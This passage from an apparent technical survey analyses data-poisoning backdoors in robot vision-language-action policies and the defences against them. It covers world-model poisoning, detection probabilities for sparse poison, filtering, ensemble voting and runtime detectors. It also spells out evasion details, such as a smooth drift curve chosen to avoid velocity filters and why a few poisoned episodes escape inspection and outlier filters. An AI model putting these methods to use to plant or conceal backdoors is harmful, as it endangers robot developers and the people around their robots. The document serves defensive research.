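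The copies would also show the planted behaviour on ten kinds of robot, so a backdoor that would otherwise work on only one might work on more. Fine-tuning on the augmented data improved the success of OpenVLA and π0 by 24 to 45% on robot and gripper combinations they had not seen, so ordinary skills can transfer to new robots this way. The researchers did not test poisoned recordings. A trigger object on the table would presumably still appear in the copies, since the pipeline preserves the scene, but a trigger based on joint angles would be lost, because another arm reaches the same point with different angles.

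*Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that GR00T N1, a policy for humanoid robots, trained on 300,000 trajectories generated by a video model and 780,000 simulated ones. Sampling weights can limit synthetic data's share of training. One data source in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* has 116 million frames of synthetic demonstrations, over five times as many as DROID. The developers capped its weight at DROID's, about 20%, so training sampled each synthetic frame less than a fifth as often as a DROID frame. With such a cap, generating more copies adds variety but does not increase how often the policy trains on that source.

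### Recordings altered to mislead a world model

A world model predicts how a scene will develop, given the current image and either an instruction or a robot action. Developers can use one to generate new demonstrations from a few real frames. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who supplies teleoperated recordings that show only safe behaviour. The attacker slightly alters the video frames so that the world model generates demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. The actions are unchanged, so a policy trained directly on the recordings should behave normally. A count of dangerous demonstrations in the pool of recordings would be zero. The attacker needs full access to the developer's world model, which is plausible only if the developer uses a public one.

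Researchers fine-tuned Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a public world model, on LIBERO and tried to make it show the robot arm handling dangerous objects, such as putting a metal fork on a plate that was going into the microwave. For each of nine objects, they altered five inputs and generated four videos from each. With a familiar camera position and a specific instruction, the attack succeeded in 4% of videos on average, and never for six of the objects. With an unfamiliar camera position and a vague instruction, the average was 42%, ranging from 5% for a bottle of oil to 100% for a gun. (The averages are calculated.) Without the attack, the rate was about 1% or less.

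If a developer generates k videos from each altered recording and a fraction f of them show the planted behaviour, m altered recordings yield kfm poisoned demonstrations. If k is assumed to be 100, one altered recording would yield four poisoned demonstrations at the lower success rate and 42 at the higher. Rathbun and colleagues did not measure this multiplication or train a VLA on the videos. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos, and the network meant to recover the robot's actions from the images was too inaccurate on the new scenes.

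They did implant a complete backdoor in simpler policies, which learned by trial and error inside a world model instead of by imitation. In a simulated navigation task, they altered 5% of the starting states. The policies usually took the attacker's chosen action when the trigger was present and otherwise performed as well as unpoisoned ones. With a second world model, which was harder to mislead, they altered 25% of the starting states. Someone who supplies one small source dataset would be unlikely to control that large a share.

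## What the required number means for checking training data

Suppose the maintainer of the earlier LeRobot collection watches a random 1% of its 22,900 episodes. The sample will include at least one poisoned episode about 90% of the time if an attack takes 230 of them, but only about 3% of the time if it takes three.

In general, inspecting a random share f of a collection finds at least one of m poisoned episodes with a probability of about

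P = 1 − (1 − f)^m

The table applies this to 22,900 episodes. The figure of 43 comes from the earlier estimate that matched the exposures in the Lego experiment. All the results are calculated.

| Poisoned episodes | Chance that a 1% sample includes one | Episodes to inspect for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14,500 (63%) |
| 43 | 35% | 1,540 (7%) |
| 230 | 90% | 300 (1.3%) |

Under the fixed-fraction hypothesis, the number of episodes an inspector has to watch does not grow with the pool. At a poisoning rate of 1%, watching about 300 random episodes gives a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one, whether the pool holds 22,900 episodes or a million. If three poisoned episodes are always enough, the inspector has to watch 63% of any pool for the same chance. At 15 seconds per episode, the length of the Lego recordings, that takes about 60 hours for the 22,900 episodes in the LeRobot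 collection and about 2,600 hours for a million.

The chance of catching poisoned recordings also depends on how the attacker spreads them. Watching one episode from each of the collection's 481 datasets would expose a dataset that contained only poisoned episodes. If an average-size dataset of 48 episodes contained three poisoned ones, the same check would find one only about 6% of the time.

### What an inspector would have to notice

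The formula holds only if the inspector recognises every poisoned episode they watch. If they have a 50% chance of recognising each one, they will miss all three one time in eight, even if they watch the whole collection.

The Lego poison of Bühler and Schutera would be easy to recognise because each poisoned episode repeats a single still image. A script that compares successive frames could find every such episode without sampling, and a list of rare words in the instructions would show the invented command. An attacker who wanted to avoid these checks would need more natural recordings, and possibly more than three of them.

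Xu, Shang and colleagues designed their drift attack to look natural. They scale the drift with a polynomial,

S(τ) = 6τ⁵ − 15τ⁴ + 10τ³

where τ runs from 0 to 1 over the attack. The curve's slope and curvature are zero at both ends, so the drift begins without the jolt that a filter on velocity or acceleration would catch. The attack alters only the last part of the approach, when the gripper is within 15 centimetres of the object.

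The attack can still leave two detectable signs, however. The formula adds S to the recorded action, which is already a change in position, so the extra velocity is greatest when the attack ends, and it disappears abruptly if the recording continues. The attack also leaves the video unchanged, so the recorded actions add up to a different path from the one the arm follows on screen. A filter could check for this mismatch, unless the attacker recorded an arm that really drifted.

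Xu, Shang and colleagues say human evaluators can't see the drift, and support this with video frames and a plot of the arm's path. The frames and plot come from a robot responding to the trigger, so they don't show whether a reviewer would notice the poisoned training recordings.

They also found that the training loss followed the same curve with and without poison. The same would probably happen with any sparse poison, smooth or not. If a share p of the samples is poisoned and the policy's error on them is k times the usual error, the average error rises by a fraction p(k − 1). With three poisoned episodes in 22,900 and three times the usual error on them, the rise is 0.03% (calculated). The error on each episode would be more informative.

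### Filters that discard outliers

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes dataset sanitisation as a dominant defence before training. The developer examines how a network represents each training example, then removes or repairs those that look anomalous.

Suppose a filter discards the most unusual 1% of the LeRobot collection, or 229 episodes. Episodes with clumsy grasps, bumped cameras or rare robots could easily account for all 229. A poisoned episode that is no more likely than the others to look unusual has a 1% chance of being discarded.

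Sparse poisoned examples are also hard to detect statistically. Some filters compute the direction in which the representations vary most, because a cluster of poisoned examples adds variance in its own direction. A cluster at distance D from the rest adds roughly pD², where p is the poisoned share. To match an ordinary standard deviation of σ, the cluster has to be σ/√p away, which is 10 standard deviations at a 1% poisoning rate but about 87 for three poisoned episodes in 22,900 (calculated).

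Filtering is also harder than inspection, because an inspector needs to find only one poisoned episode to start investigating its contributor, while a filter has to remove nearly all of them. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned episodes, an attacker who needs 230 in the final dataset must submit 2,300, and one who needs three must submit 30. A contributor could still upload 30 episodes without standing out.

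Researchers have mostly developed these methods for image classifiers whose training data contains far more poison. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a network branch meant to absorb the backdoor before the main network learns it. The branch works faster when there is more poison. The tests covered poisoning rates from 1%, which the paper calls "extremely low", to 50%. At 1%, the defence still blocked most of the backdoor, with some loss of ordinary accuracy against two attacks. Three poisoned episodes in 22,900 is a rate about 76 times lower than 1%.

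### Training many policies and taking a vote

Another approach limits what a poisoned recording can do, so the developer doesn't have to find it. *COPA* (2022) applies this to offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded experience and rewards. The developer divides the recordings into groups, trains one policy on each group and combines the policies' outputs. A recording's group depends only on the recording itself, so adding a poisoned one changes only one group.

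Suppose 50 policies vote on the gripper while the arm carries a cup, and without poison 40 would vote to keep it closed and 10 to open it. Each added recording can change at most one vote, which reduces the lead by two. With m poisoned recordings, the gripper stays closed as long as

40 − m > 10 + m

so the vote provably tolerates 14, whatever they contain. The votes that count are those the clean policies would cast with the trigger in view, and an unfamiliar trigger might already have narrowed the lead.

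This defence suits the near-constant hypothesis, since 14 is well above three. Defending against 230 poisoned episodes would require 461 policies, each trained on about 50 episodes, even if the vote were unanimous.

A developer can train more policies when each one needs less data, which is how the Lethal Dose Conjecture links learning efficiency to robustness. Wang and colleagues doubled the guaranteed tolerance to poisoning on a set of small photographs and tripled it on traffic signs by changing only the data augmentation. Robot developers could reduce the data each policy needs by starting all 50 from one pretrained VLA, but a backdoor in that VLA would then affect every vote.

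A gripper command is easy to vote on because it has two values. Arm movements are continuous, so 50 policies will usually propose 50 slightly different movements. The developer could take the median of each coordinate instead. With 51 policies, three corrupted ones can shift the median by at most three places in the sorted list. But even small shifts can add up over a chunk of actions, as they do in the drift attack. And if half the policies would pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the median may steer the arm into it.

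*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees that a discrete action stays the same, and also defines a guarantee that doesn't require exact agreement. This second guarantee is a lower bound on the policy's expected total reward under an attack of a given size. If a robot earned a reward of one for finishing its task and zero otherwise, the bound would be a guaranteed minimum success rate. The survey by Li, Yin and colleagues lists certified robustness for whole robot trajectories as an open problem.

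The compute required is another obstacle. Fifty copies of OpenVLA have 350 billion parameters in total, and every copy would have to run whenever the robot needed new actions. Each policy would also have too little data to learn most tasks. The LeRobot datasets average 48 episodes, so splitting them among 50 policies would give each policy about one episode from each dataset.

### Limits on each contributor

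A pool's operators could limit how many episodes each account contributes. With a limit of 100, an attacker would need 100 accounts to poison 1% of a million-episode mixture, but only one account if three poisoned episodes were enough. The limit would also exclude a lot of data from honest users, since contributors to the newer LeRobot collection uploaded an average of 215 episodes each.

Limiting each contributor's sampling weight has the same problem. In the earlier example, 300 exposures are enough and training draws 2.56 million samples. To keep a contributor who uploads only poison below 300 exposures, the developer would have to limit that contributor to 0.012% of the samples. An equal share among 235 contributors is 0.43%, about 36 times as much.

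Capping each recording's amplification factor looks more practical. Octo's weights gave an episode from Stanford Hydra about 67,000 exposures. With a cap of 5, it would have had about 3,800. A cap wouldn't rule out a backdoor, but it would limit how much a small source can multiply a contributor's influence. It would also reduce training on small datasets that developers have good reason to favour.

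Grouping the vote by contributor would be stronger in principle, because a contributor with one account could then change only one policy, however many episodes they uploaded, though someone with several accounts could still change more than one.

### Checking actions instead of recordings

The DropVLA study by Xu and colleagues proposes checks on actions such as opening the gripper, though it doesn't test them. Before carrying out such an action, the robot would compare the command with its own recent state or the forces on the gripper, and delay the action if they were inconsistent. This could stop the robot from dropping a cup, however many demonstrations the attacker had poisoned. The check would have to run before the command reached the motors, because in the study's simulation the gripper opened, on average, within 7 to 9 milliseconds of the red dot appearing. A check on the gripper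 wouldn't stop an attack that made the arm drift or made the robot carefully perform the wrong task.

They also suggest testing a policy with small changes to the image around critical moments. This could easily miss a backdoor, since in their own results moving the red dot to the centre of the image almost completely disabled the backdoor. For the data, they advise tracking where episodes come from and giving less weight to rare or nearly identical ones with suspicious gripper commands. That could catch duplicated poisoned episodes, but it might also reduce the weight of legitimate recordings from uncommon robots.

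### Defences tested on robot policies

Several recent defences monitor the policy while it runs. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small image region that makes the network's internal state abnormal, then paints over it. This reduced the success rate of the *BadVLA* attack from 100% to an average of 7%. Image compression, added noise and an audit of the weights left the success rate at 99.9% or higher on average.

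But *BadVLA* requires control of training, and it may be unusually easy to detect because it is designed to make the network represent triggered images very differently from ordinary ones. *TMT* (2026) tested detectors on seven LIBERO tasks that were new to them. One detector, TrustVLA, flagged every episode with the BadVLA trigger, but only 18% of those with the GoBA trigger and 0.4% of those with the DropVLA trigger. In the GoBA test, it also raised false alarms in half of the ordinary episodes. Unlike BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA are attacks that a data contributor could carry out.

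TMT's own detector learns how the policy's internal representations normally look and change from layer to layer. It caught 100% of BadVLA episodes, 83% of GoBA episodes and 74% of DropVLA episodes, with false alarms in at most 8.6% of ordinary episodes. But it must first catch an attack on a familiar task to choose which layers to monitor. Without this layer selection, it caught only 15% of DropVLA episodes. Its DropVLA alarms also came almost six policy queries after the trigger on average, which may be too late to save a dropped object. On a real arm under GoBA, both TMT's detector and a much simpler one caught every attack without a false alarm.

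*TMT* also reports that retraining backdoored policies to act normally when the trigger was present restored task success from almost zero to at least 92%. The retraining used paired scenes with and without the trigger, so a defender would already have to know what the trigger was.

These results provide little evidence about sparse poison. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, tested a similar method of erasing triggers from images, mainly at a 30% poisoning rate. It reduced attack success from at least 90% to between 3% and 13%. It also worked at the other rates they tested, but they did not look for the smallest number of poisoned demonstrations that would defeat it.

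Two other studies tested defences against much less poison. In one, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues poisoned five demonstrations for an industrial arm. After they fine-tuned on clean data, the attack still worked in three or four of five trials, and the robot never completed its task. When they erased suspicious objects outside the work area, the attack worked in one of five trials, and the robot completed its task in all five. Erasing objects had little effect on the arm's working speed, but it would miss a trigger word or a mark on the item being handled.

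Huang and colleagues planted their own backdoor at a 1% poisoning rate and then tried to remove it. Its target success rate fell only from 86.4% to 73.4% after 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, and to 72.6% when they blurred the images. These attackers controlled training, so a backdoor planted through data alone might be easier to remove. Neither study varied the number of poisoned demonstrations in its defence tests, so it is unknown whether a backdoor learned from three demonstrations is easier to detect or remove than one learned from fifty.
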